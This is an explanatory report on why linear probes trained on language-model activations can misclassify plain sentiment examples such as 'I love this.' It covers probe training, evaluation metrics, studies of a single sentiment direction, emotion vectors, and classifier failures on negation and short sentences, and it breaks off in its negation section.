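# Why linear probes can miss plain examples of a concept: the case of sentiment in language models

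## What is a linear probe, and what does it mean for a concept to be linearly encoded?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out whether a concept can be read from them. Training the probe doesn't change the network. In a language model, the concept might be a text's grammaticality, truth, or sentiment (whether it expresses a positive or negative attitude). Probes need little extra computation because the model computes its activations anyway, and they are now used in products as well as research. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that contributed to probes now screening requests to Gemini for misuse.

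Linear probes score well on sentiment. In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Meta's Llama models and correctly classified 96.05% of 1,821 test sentences from SST-2, a benchmark of one-sentence film reviews. Suppose a probe with a similar record labels "I love this." negative. This example is invented, but it fairly represents the failure this report examines. The error would be puzzling because film critics hedge, joke, and mix praise with criticism, so their sentences should be harder to classify than a plain three-word statement.

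It is puzzling that a probe misses plain examples only if we assume that texts that are easy for a reader are also easy for a probe. A probe computes a weighted sum of numbers, and nothing in that sum marks a text as easy. A test accuracy of 96.05% means the probe got about 72 sentences wrong, but we can't tell from the accuracy alone whether those include plain examples.

### Activations and the residual stream

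A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "I love this." is roughly four tokens, counting the full stop. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers.

Most probing work relies on the description of this process in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer takes the stream as input and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. When discussing probes, this report uses "activation" to mean this vector at one layer for one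 token. A 32-layer model therefore produces 128 activations for our four tokens, and researchers have to choose which to probe.

The attention heads in each layer also move information between tokens, by reading from the residual stream at one token and writing to the stream at another. In a model that generates text from left to right, they can only move information from earlier tokens to later ones. So the vector at the full stop, a token with no sentiment of its own, may carry information that the model picked up at "love". Many researchers probe the last token of a sentence, which would make no sense if information didn't move between tokens.

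### How researchers train a probe

The name comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, which compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. At each layer of an image classifier, they fitted a linear classifier to predict the image's label, and they blocked the training signal from flowing back so that the probes could not change the network. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the probes' error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block, with almost no increases along the way, even though nobody had trained the intermediate layers to make the classes linearly separable.

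The practice of probing is slightly older than the name. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method's use in language research, traces the practice to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties.

For sentiment the procedure goes like this, with the choices that Di Palma and colleagues made:

1. Collect texts with labels. SST-2 supplied 6,920 training sentences, each marked positive or negative.
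2. Run every text through the model and save the residual stream.
3. Pick a layer, and pick a way to get from many tokens to one vector. The usual choices are the last token's activation and the average over all tokens. Di Palma and colleagues tried six, including one that strings together the average, the maximum and the minimum of each entry.
4. Fit a classifier to the vectors and labels, most often by logistic regression.
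5. Measure it on held-out texts, which played no part in the fitting.

Logistic regression finds the weights that make the training labels most probable. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights, because an activation has so many entries that a probe could otherwise fit chance patterns in the training set. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), for instance, tunes the strength of this penalty on a separate development set. A linear support vector machine (SVM), the other common choice, uses the same kind of weighted sum but a different criterion for choosing the weights.

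The choice of layer and token matters a good deal. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) reports that sentiment accuracy for Dream, a 7-billion-parameter language model, rises from 88.5% at the lowest layer to above 97% at higher layers. Di Palma and colleagues give the example "I'm happy because my name is XYZ", where the sentiment comes early, so the last token may be a poor place to look for it.

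However, if researchers try several hundred probes and report the one with the best test score, part of that score is luck. To avoid this, they can choose the probe using other data and use the test set only once. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) did this with probes trained for every pair of layer and token position to predict whether a model would solve a problem. Di Palma and colleagues list only training and test splits and report their top performers, so their 96.05% may be slightly too high. The overestimate is probably small, because their best last-token probe on the same model, a linear SVM, got 95.33%.

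The probe is linear, even though a small neural network might score higher, because it is supposed to measure what the activations encode, and a more flexible probe can learn the task itself. Belinkov describes a test in which Hewitt and Liang trained probes on randomly assigned labels, which a probe could fit only by memorising them. Non-linear probes could often do this, but linear probes were much worse at it. When a linear probe succeeds on the real labels, more of its success can therefore be attributed to the activations.

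### The score

Once trained, a linear probe is a short formula:

score = w · x + b

Here x is the activation, w is a list of weights, one for each entry of x, and b is a constant called the bias. The dot means multiplying each entry of x by its weight and adding up the products. If the score is above the threshold, usually 0, the probe outputs "positive". Logistic regression also turns the score into a probability using the function 1/(1 + e^(−score)), which converts a score of 0 to 50%.

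Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to illustrate the idea. The example here uses w = (3, −4), b = −1 and three invented activations.

| Text | x | Score | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long, glowing review | (3, 1) | 9 − 4 − 1 = 4 | 98% |
| A long, scathing review | (1, 2) | 3 − 8 − 1 = −6 | 0.2% |
| "I love this." | (1, 0.6) | 3 − 2.4 − 1 = −0.4 | 40% |

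The probe gets both reviews right with room to spare, and the plain case wrong.

The weight vector has length 5, so its direction is the unit vector (0.6, −0.8). The projections of the three activations on this direction are 1.0, −1.0 and 0.12, and the probe outputs "positive" for anything above 0.2. "I love this." has the projection 0.12, which is positive but below that threshold, so the probe mislabels it. Changing b from −1 to 0 raises its score to 0.6, and the probe then labels it and the two reviews correctly.

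If the sentence had landed at (1, 2.5) instead, its score would be −8, lower than the scathing review's. No choice of b could then classify the praise as positive and the scathing review as negative. This error comes from the direction, or from where the model placed the sentence, and someone who sees only the label "negative" can't tell it from the milder error above.

Averaging over tokens can also make a probe miss a plain example. Because the score is linear, the score of an average activation equals the average of the tokens' scores, which is how Kramár and colleagues write the formula. Suppose that in "I love this.", "love" scores 2 and the other three tokens score −1.2 each. The average is −0.4, because the three tokens that carry no sentiment outweigh the one that does.

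### What the test numbers measure

Accuracy is the share of all texts that the probe labels correctly. It combines two kinds of error that can have quite different rates. Precision is the share of texts labelled positive that are positive, and recall is the share of positive texts that the probe labels positive. Labelling "I love this." as negative lowers recall.

Imagine 1,000 texts, of which 100 are positive, and one probe with two different thresholds.

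| | Threshold at 0 | Threshold at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive texts caught | 60 | 100 |
| Positive texts missed | 40 | 0 |
| Other texts wrongly labelled positive | 2 | 2 |
| Other texts correctly left alone | 898 | 898 |
| Accuracy | 95.8% | 99.8% |
| Precision | 96.8% | 98.0% |
| Recall | 60% | 100% |
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.998 |

With the threshold at 0, accuracy and precision are both high even though the probe misses two in five positive texts. Accuracy stays high because positive texts are rare here, and the other 900 texts make up most of the total. By contrast, on a benchmark that is half positive and half negative, a probe with 96% accuracy can miss at most 8% of the positive texts.

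The last row gives the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive text scores above a randomly chosen text from the rest. A value of 0.5 amounts to guessing. In this example the 40 missed texts all score between −1 and 0, the two false alarms score higher than everything else, and the remaining 898 texts score below −1. Every positive text therefore outranks 898 of the 900 others, which makes 0.998. The ranking is nearly perfect, and the threshold at 0 cuts through the middle of the positive texts. AUROC is blind to this, since it involves no threshold at all. (Nor does b affect it, because b shifts every score by the same amount. The probe in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* has no bias term, and its results come as AUROC.)

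People sometimes set the threshold high on purpose. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs on validation data by minimising a weighted mix of false alarms and misses, giving the most weight to false alarms on innocent requests. This is sensible when nearly all the traffic is innocent, but it means that the builders of such a probe knowingly accepted some of its misses.

All of these numbers can be high even when a probe fails on a small group of inputs. Suppose 20 of the 1,821 SST-2 test sentences were as short and plain as "I love this." Missing all 20 would lower a probe's accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points. Similarly, if one of 100 positive texts scores below everything else, AUROC falls by only 0.01. Measuring how a probe does on plain cases requires collecting such cases and counting its errors on them.

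### Three things "linearly encoded" can mean

When a probe does well, researchers often write that the model encodes the concept linearly. Belinkov criticizes the literature for drawing several different conclusions from a good probing score, often in undefined terms. For sentiment, three claims should be kept separate, because a probe's failure on a plain example has different implications for each.

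**A concept is decodable if a linear probe can read it.** High accuracy on held-out texts is direct evidence of this. How much a missed plain example weakens the claim depends on how broad the claim is. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature as linearly accessible only if one set of weights recovers its value, to within a fixed error, for every text in a given set. By that standard, a single error above the limit disqualifies the probe for any set that includes the missed sentence, although different weights might still pass. An accuracy figure supports the weaker claim that a probe can usually read sentiment on texts like those in the benchmark, and one miss doesn't refute that claim.

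**The model itself uses that direction.** This claim means that later layers read sentiment from the direction, and that changing the activations along it changes the output. Belinkov points out that the probe is trained separately from the model, so a probing score shows a correlation and cannot show that the model uses the direction. Testing for use requires an intervention, such as ablation (removing the direction from the activations) or steering (adding more of it). *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) reports both correlational and causal tests of its sentiment directions.

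When a probe misclassifies a plain example such as "I love this.", we can conclude very little about whether the model uses the probe's direction until somebody checks how the model continues the same sentence. If the model continues it as it would any other praise, it must be getting the sentiment from somewhere else, or from the same direction with a different cut-off. If the model continues it as it would a complaint, the probe may have read the model correctly and the model may have misjudged the sentence.

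One claim is that **the direction holds everything the model represents about the concept, in every context**. This is far stronger than the other two claims, but it is easy to assume without noticing when talking about "the" sentiment direction. There is already reason to doubt it for sentiment. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found a stable shared direction, but most of the difference between matched positive and negative texts lay outside it.

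A missed plain case can seriously weaken this claim, since "every context" includes three-word sentences. But if a positive sentence scores −0.4 against a threshold of 0, that suggests the threshold is badly placed, not that the direction is wrong. A miss is more serious when the sentence scores below plain complaints but the model later treats it as praise. Even then, the model may encode part of the sentiment outside the direction, or the probe's weights may be a poor estimate of the model's direction.

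Garg and colleagues give a reason to take the second explanation seriously. The vector along which a model writes a feature can differ from the vector that best reads it. For example, suppose a model stores "cat" and "happy" along two directions that partly overlap. To read "cat" without interference from "happy", a probe's direction has to be perpendicular to the "happy" direction, so it can't line up exactly with the "cat" direction.

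## Do language models encode sentiment along one direction?

Sentiment is mostly encoded along one direction, at least in the small models that researchers have studied most closely. In GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of open models, overwriting one number in an activation can change the model's assessment of a film from positive to negative. The effect is much weaker on real reviews than on the made-up sentences used to find the direction. The accuracy of over 90% often cited with this finding applies to only a tiny fraction of the words in a text.

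The idea is older than transformers. In 2017 Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever reported a "sentiment neuron" in an LSTM, an earlier type of network that processes text one step at a time. A single neuron is the simplest kind of direction, since its weight vector has only one non-zero entry. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), a study of emotion in open models, reports that later analysis suggested emotional content was spread across many neurons. This is evidence against a special neuron, but sentiment could still lie along one direction, because a direction can have thousands of non-zero entries. The directions that Tigges and colleagues found in transformers in 2023 were spread out in this way.

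### Finding the direction

In *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, the published version of that work, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) mainly used GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They wanted the simplest task they could think of, so that even their smallest models could do it. They wrote the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is" and filled both blanks with either positive words ("incredible", "enjoyed") or negative ones ("horrible", "hated"). The model then supplies the next word, such as "great" or "terrible".

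Every sentence in this dataset is therefore a plain example of sentiment. Most sentiment probes are trained on benchmark reviews, but this direction was found using plain sentences and then tested on reviews.

At each layer, Tigges and colleagues took the activation at the adjective and used several methods to look for a sentiment direction. One was logistic regression, the ordinary linear probe, with its weight vector scaled to length 1. Another was 2-means, which splits the activations into two clusters without using the labels and takes the direction from one cluster's average to the other's.

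Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a direction that changes the model's output, rather than one that separates the adjectives, as logistic regression does. It takes a positive and a negative sentence, swaps their values along a candidate direction, and measures how far the model's next-word predictions move towards the opposite sentiment. It then adjusts the direction to make that movement larger.

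These methods could have found quite different directions. The researchers compared them using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The figures below are for the first layer of five models.

| Model | 2-means and logistic regression | DAS and logistic regression | DAS and 2-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8b | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
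| Qwen-1.8B | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| StableLM-3B | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

A random direction never got above 0.05, so all of these are far from chance. Tigges and colleagues conclude that the methods give noisy versions of one direction. That is reasonable for Pythia-2.8b, where 2-means and logistic regression are about 18 degrees apart, but harder to accept for StableLM-3B, where DAS and 2-means are about 73 degrees apart.

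The direction also worked on words that had played no part in the fitting. In GPT-2 small, the 2-means direction correctly sorted all the held-out adjectives and all the verbs at layers 1 to 9, although it came from adjectives alone. It did worse on adverbs, in sentences about a traveller who walks somewhere cheerfully or miserably. Accuracy there ranged from 55% to 84% over layers 1 to 11, and guessing would get about 50%. Those sentences are about as plain as the film template, so this is an early sign that a direction can be perfect on one sort of plain case and poor on another. (It is a result for 2-means, not for a probe with labelled training data.)

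### Swapping the value along the direction

To find out whether the model also uses the direction, Tigges and colleagues changed the activations along it. They ran the model on two texts of equal length and opposite sentiment, and gave one text's activation x the projection that the other text's activation y has on the direction d:

new x = x + (y · d − x · d) d

The swap leaves everything perpendicular to d unchanged. For the invented reviews in the previous section, d is (0.6, −0.8). The scathing review at (1, 2) has a projection of −1.0 and the glowing one has 1.0, so the swap moves the scathing review by 2 × (0.6, −0.8), to (2.2, 0.4). The probe now scores it 4, the same as the glowing review. The arithmetic guarantees this score, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the model also treats the altered activation as praise.

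The researchers compared the model's scores for positive and negative next words and counted how often the swap changed which scored higher. These are the results for Pythia-1.4b, each at the best layer.

| Direction | Template sentences | Stanford Sentiment Treebank phrases |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| 2-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Random | 0% | 0.6% |

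This test used 460 pairs of phrases from the Treebank, the collection of film-review sentences that SST-2 comes from. The template test seems to have been much smaller. All its percentages are multiples of 1/22, so it may have had as few as 22 pairs.

A direction found from a few dozen adjectives flipped the model's answer on half of the Treebank pairs, even though the swap happened in only one layer. The ordinary probe's direction (the logistic regression row) flipped about one in six answers on these real phrases. It still had some effect on the others. On average, the swap moved the gap between positive and negative words by 30.8%, where 50% would bring the model to a tie and 100% would exactly reverse its preference.

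Overfitting may explain part of DAS's large advantage, since DAS trains on the same effect that the test measures. Tigges and colleagues warn that it can overfit and can push activations into states that never occur naturally. But overfitting to the template can't explain the whole advantage, because it carried over to the Treebank, which DAS hadn't trained on. A simpler explanation is that the best vector for reading a feature need not be the best one for changing it, as Garg and colleagues argued. If so, a logistic regression probe can read sentiment well from a direction even if changing activations along it has little effect on the output.

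The same experiments also give a reason to think sentiment lies along one direction rather than two or three. DAS can search for a plane or a three-dimensional space, which can capture more than a line. The extra dimensions made almost no difference on the template, and on the Treebank they reduced flips from 53.5% for one dimension to 49.0% for two and 39.4% for three. If sentiment needed several directions that the template could reveal, the larger spaces should have transferred better to the Treebank.

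Adding multiples of the direction to a model's activations also changes the sentiment of the text it generates. The researchers gave GPT-2 small the start of an enthusiastic film review and added larger and larger negative multiples of the direction to its first layer. The continuations became steadily more negative, and the text stayed fairly coherent.

### Removing the direction

A swap replaces one text's value with another's. Ablation removes the differences between texts, for example by setting every projection to the same average value. Tigges and colleagues did this with the DAS directions in Pythia-2.8b, at every token and every layer. (They fitted each layer separately, so "one direction" here means one at each layer.)

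On Treebank sentences, accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. On IMDB, a set of longer film reviews, it fell from 100% to 57%. Guessing gets 50%, so the ablation removed 38 of the model's 50 points above chance on the Treebank and 43 of 50 on IMDB. Ablating random directions lowered Treebank accuracy by less than 1%, which shows that ablation alone doesn't cause the drop.

The starting figure is 100% because the researchers kept only the examples that the model already classified correctly. For the swaps on Treebank phrases, they discarded 17% of the examples. This filtering makes sense because they can't flip a right answer that the model never gave. It also means the results describe only how the model gets to its right answers, and exclude any plain sentence that the model misjudges.

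The model also kept some of its ability after ablation, scoring 12 points above chance on the Treebank. Tigges and colleagues suggest that they may have missed some of the circuitry, or that later components repaired part of the damage. In GPT-2 small, too, one direction carried most but not all of the sentiment, even on the simple film template. The researchers identified nine attention heads that account for most of the model's performance on that template, and swapped what those heads receive from the adjective and the verb. Swapping along the sentiment direction alone flipped 58.3% of the answers, while swapping along all directions flipped 97%.

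### Why commas carry sentiment

Tigges and colleagues found that commas, full stops and some nouns carry sentiment from earlier words, and that the model depends on this information. They call this summarization, because the model gathers the sentiment of a phrase at one token and reads it from there later.

They first showed this with a story about two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them. Both receive an invitation to a gala, and the model has to predict whether one of them feels "excited" or "nervous". In Pythia-2.8b, the researchers replaced the information that attention heads pick up from particular tokens with the information from a story with the opposite preferences. Replacing it at the phrases that state the preferences ("Jack loves parties") reduced the gap between the two answers by 38%. Replacing it only at the commas and full stops reduced the gap by 37%, so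 the punctuation mattered about as much as the phrases.

On the Treebank, they removed the DAS sentiment direction only at commas. Accuracy fell from 100% to 82%, nearly half the drop from removing it everywhere. When they instead replaced the entire activation at every comma with an average comma activation, which deletes everything specific to that sentence, accuracy fell to 81%. So on this task, nearly everything the model needed from the commas lay along the DAS direction. This comparison may be better evidence for a single direction than the larger drops above, because it also measures how much accuracy depended on the commas in total.

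This also affects where a probe should read. The model relied more on punctuation when more filler text followed each phrase. The full stops had 0.29 times the effect of the phrases before them when the story had no filler, and 1.15 times the effect with 22 tokens of filler after each phrase. A model continuing "I love this." can look back at "love", so it may have little need for a strong summary at the full stop, where a last-token probe reads. This is an inference from the story experiment, since Tigges and colleagues didn't test three-word sentences.

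### What the 90% accuracy covers

Tigges and colleagues tested whether the direction tracks sentiment outside film reviews by projecting tokens from OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, onto the first-layer directions in GPT-2 small. They took the tokens with the top and bottom 0.1% of scores and compared those scores with GPT-4's labels of each token as positive or negative in context. The direction found by logistic regression matched GPT-4's labels for 90.5% of these tokens. The directions found by the other methods matched for 80.8% to 86.4%. The DAS direction had the lowest rate, although it was the best at changing the model's output.

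The 90.5% figure measures how often an extreme score is right, not how many sentiment words get an extreme score. Suppose 50,000 of a million tokens express some sentiment (an invented but modest share), and the extremes contain 2,000 tokens. If 90.5% of those are right, the direction has correctly picked out 1,810 sentiment words, or 3.6% of the total. The remaining 48,190 are in the middle. A less extreme threshold would catch more of them, but the 90.5% figure doesn't apply to it.

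Tigges and colleagues divided the whole range of scores, including the middle, into 20 equal intervals and had GPT-4 label 20 tokens from each. Neutral words dominated the centre. But most tokens in ordinary text are neutral, so they would dominate the centre even if it also contained many instances of "love" and "hate", and 20 tokens per interval are too few to tell whether it did. The researchers also say in the preprint that people checked GPT-4's labels only cursorily.

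The tokens shown with strong scores include "joy" and "misery", as expected, but also medical terms and proper names such as Walt Disney World, Mitt Romney and Bashar Assad, even though a name doesn't express an attitude. In the first layer, the direction seems closer to tracking whether a word occurs in pleasant or unpleasant contexts than to tracking sentiment itself. The two usually agree, but they could differ in a plain sentence that praises something with bad associations.

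The model may instead encode sentiment along two directions, one for positive and one for negative. Tigges and colleagues point out that the evidence can't settle which description is right, because they also found a direction for how emotionally charged a word is, whether positive or negative. Call the charge direction c and the sentiment direction s. Then c + s points to positive words and c − s to negative ones. Adding and subtracting these two recovers the directions of c and s, so both pairs span the same plane. A probe that learns only to tell positive from negative will find something like s and miss c, so it can't tell a neutral sentence from one whose charge it failed to detect.

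They also suspect that their direction would split into more specific kinds of sentiment on closer inspection. Consistent with this, Du and colleagues found that most of the difference between matched positive and negative texts lies outside the shared direction.

### Evidence from 2026

If sentiment is a direction in each model, a probe from one model should work in another after a suitable change of coordinates. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, tested this with an SST-2 probe from Pythia-70m. They ran 2,000 unlabelled texts through this model and a larger one, then used linear regression on the larger model's activations to predict the single number that the small model's probe computes for each text. They used no sentiment labels for the larger model.

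The transferred probe reached an AUROC of 0.875 on Pythia-410m, compared with 0.885 for a new probe trained with full labels. On Pythia-160m, the figures were 0.846 and 0.859. So reviews fall in much the same order along a line in the two models, and a linear map is enough to convert one line to the other.

However, the probes are mediocre. The transferred probe's balanced accuracy on Pythia-410m (the average of its accuracy on positive and on negative reviews) was 80%, and much of that might come from single words. In a separate sentiment experiment, Lee and Kondor trained a classifier on word and word-pair frequencies, without a language model, and it scored 0.834. If the test texts are comparable, the Pythia probes are only slightly better than counting words.

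Larger models give a much clearer result. A sentiment probe from Qwen-2.5-7B transferred to Mistral-7B, a model from a different company, with an AUROC of 0.972. A Qwen-2.5-7B network with random weights got 0.511, close to guessing. Lee and Kondor also removed every test text that contained any of the 50 words most indicative of sentiment. The word-frequency classifier dropped from 0.845 to 0.702, while a probe transferred to a smaller Qwen model dropped only from 0.966 to 0.944. In these models, the shared direction evidently reflects more than the presence of particular positive and negative words. However, AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks texts, so a probe can keep a high AUROC in a new model even if its cut-off is wrong there.

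Researchers can find a positive–negative axis without using sentiment labels. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) averages a model's activations over about 50 short paragraphs for each of nine emotions, then takes the line along which the nine averages differ most. That line ran from unpleasant to pleasant. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct it ranked SST-2 sentences with an AUROC of 0.772, against 0.828 for a linear probe trained on 6,920 labelled sentences. This is good evidence that valence, the pleasant–unpleasant dimension of emotion, is prominent in the activations. The small gap between the line and the probe is less impressive than it looks, because 0.828 is strangely low. Di Palma and colleagues got about 96% accuracy from a Llama model with the same number of training sentences.

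How clearly an emotion shows up also depends on the layer and the prompt. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, trained logistic regression probes for six emotions on the last token at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. On texts that a language model had written to express an emotion, the probes reached 97% at the best layer, with or without an instruction to identify the emotion. On Twitter posts, they reached 57% at the best layer without the instruction and 81% with it. So a linear probe can't always read the emotion from the last token, but asking the model about the emotion can make it readable there. They also found that emotion directions from one dataset worked on the others with little loss, which supports the idea of stable directions.

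The most detailed study of a large commercial model is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026), which examines Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions, much as a mean-difference probe does. They then removed from the resulting vectors the directions along which activations on emotionally neutral text vary most.

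The resulting vectors responded to meaning as well as vocabulary. For example, changing only the dose in a sentence about taking Tylenol from safe to dangerous changed the emotion scores. The vectors also influenced the model's choices. The researchers had the model choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

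This supports the view that models encode emotional concepts as directions, but with 171 directions rather than one. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* reports that their main axes are valence and arousal, which runs from calm to intense. Sentiment, or valence, then looks like the most important axis of a larger emotional space. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) still uses that axis alone to steer open models, while *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) ablates a seven-dimensional emotion space.

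In the Claude study, Sofroniew and colleagues started averaging at the 50th token of each story, because the emotion should be apparent by then. The vectors also responded sensibly to prompts of one or two sentences, such as a message about a dog's death, when the researchers read them just before the model's reply. But those prompts still give the model a situation to interpret, while a plain example like "I love this." has only four tokens and gives it almost no situation at all.

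## Which simple inputs do sentiment probes get wrong?

There is no good evidence that linear sentiment probes generally fail on any particular kind of simple input. Direct tests are scarce, and in the closest one the probe classified almost all plain sentences correctly. Negated phrases such as "not good" are the most credible weak point, because a probe on an early layer picks up "good" before the model has combined it with "not". Most other evidence comes from whole classifiers, and many of the reported failures may come from the label or the language model rather than the probe.

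These are the kinds of plain input on which researchers have reported failures, or on which we might expect them:

| Kind of input | Example | Why a probe might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Single word | "Flawless." | The ending "-less" often signals something bad |
| Very short sentence | "I love this." | Tokens without sentiment may outweigh "love" |
| Simple negation | "not good" | The probe may read "good" without the effect of "not" |
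| Neutral statement, two classes | "The company is Australian." | Neither available answer is right |
| Praise without an evaluative adjective | "I would buy it again." | No single word carries the praise |
| Name with strong associations | "I enjoyed Chernobyl." (the TV series) | The name may outweigh "enjoyed" |

### The closest tests of linear probes

Leung (2026) trained logistic regression probes on Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, and reported the results in a personal blog post, *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*. The 144 training sentences and 48 test sentences each put a positive or negative adjective into a fixed template, and no test adjective appeared in training. The probes got all 48 test sentences right at layer 0, the input before the model has processed it, and accuracy stayed at 100% through most of the 26 layers. In the deepest layers, the probes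 missed one or two sentences (96% to 98% accuracy).

Perfect accuracy at layer 0 shows that the probe can classify these sentences from the words' own vectors alone. "Glorious" and "wonderful" have similar vectors there, so a probe trained on one can classify the other. However, the training and test sentences shared templates, so the result doesn't show how well a probe trained on film reviews would do on these 48 sentences, which is the case where missing "I love this." would be puzzling.

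Adverbs gave worse results. Tigges and colleagues tested a 2-means direction from adjectives on their sentences about a cheerful or miserable traveller, this time in GPT-2 medium. Accuracy was 94.7% at layer 11 and 65.8% at layer 12. All the percentages are multiples of 1/38, so the number of correct sentences probably fell from 36 to 25. Someone who tested only layer 11 would think the direction worked very well on adverbs. A probe trained with labels might vary less between layers, since 2-means doesn't use labels.

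The best layer might differ between praise and complaints. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) reports that negative valence depends causally on early layers of open models, while positive valence peaks in the middle and later ones. If the same were true of what a probe can detect, an early-layer probe would miss more praise than criticism. Leung's results don't show this pattern, since the probe sorted both positive and negative adjectives perfectly at layer 0. The two findings are compatible, because a probe can detect sentiment at a layer where changing it doesn't affect the output.

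### What whole classifiers got wrong

Researchers have tested complete sentiment classifiers on plain sentences much more thoroughly than they have tested probes. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method that fills templates with words to produce many simple examples of one kind and counts the failures. Some of its tests have a known right answer. Others change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as a person's name, and count how often the prediction changes.

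They tested commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on SST-2, where the models scored 92.7% and 94.8%. These are some of the failure rates, in percent:

| Test | Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short sentence with a sentiment word | "That cabin crew is extraordinary." | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
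| Short neutral sentence | "The company is Australian." | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
| Negated negative | "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Negated neutral | "This aircraft is not private." | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |
| Negative, negated at the end | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Different person's name | "Sharon" becomes "Erin" | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
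| Different place | "Cuba" becomes "Canada" | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |

The sentences in the first row are most like "I love this.", and the two fine-tuned models almost never failed on them. Being short and plain therefore doesn't make a sentence hard for a classifier trained on film reviews. Google's service failed on 15% of these sentences, so a finished product can make such errors.

BERT and RoBERTa did very badly on neutral sentences because SST-2 has only two classes. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a prediction as neutral if the probability of "positive" was between 1/3 and 2/3, which in logistic regression corresponds to a score between −0.69 and 0.69. Training on positive and negative sentences does not teach a classifier to score neutral ones in that range. The same is true of a linear probe trained on SST-2, so this is one result we can expect to carry over.

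BERT's failure rates don't carry over to probes. Fine-tuned BERT ends in a linear classifier, much like a probe, but fine-tuning also changes the layers underneath to suit that classifier. A probe has to use the activations as they are, which could make it less accurate than fine-tuned BERT. It could also be more accurate, because researchers now probe much larger models, which may process the sentence more accurately.

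BERT and RoBERTa were 2.1 percentage points apart on SST-2, but on sentences with the negation at the end, BERT failed 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%. Probes' benchmark scores can likewise hide large differences on simple inputs.

Other researchers have edited real reviews instead of writing sentences from templates. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had crowd workers reverse the sentiment of 2,440 IMDB reviews with as few changes as possible. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and the rating from 3 stars to 8. A Bi-LSTM (a network that reads text in both directions) trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of the original test reviews correctly but only 55.7% of the edited ones, where guessing would get about 50%.

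Kaushik and colleagues saw a similar pattern in linear classifiers, though BERT performed better. The linear classifiers used word frequencies rather than a language model's activations, so they were not probes. Probes could have the same problem, because a classifier trained on reviews can rely on features that correlate with sentiment, such as the film's genre. But the edited reviews were often long, so the experiment provides little evidence about three-word sentences.

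Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed a related test in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. A contrast set consists of slightly altered versions of a test example, usually with a different correct label, and it shows whether the classifier's boundary is in the right place around that example. This would work just as well for a linear probe. For example, "I love this." could be paired with "I hate this." and "I loved this until today."

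### Negation

We can only say that a classifier got a negated phrase wrong if we know the phrase's correct label. "Not good" is clearly negative, but "not terrible" isn't clearly positive. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020), an overview of the field, describes research finding that negators tend to make positive words negative but make negative words only less negative.

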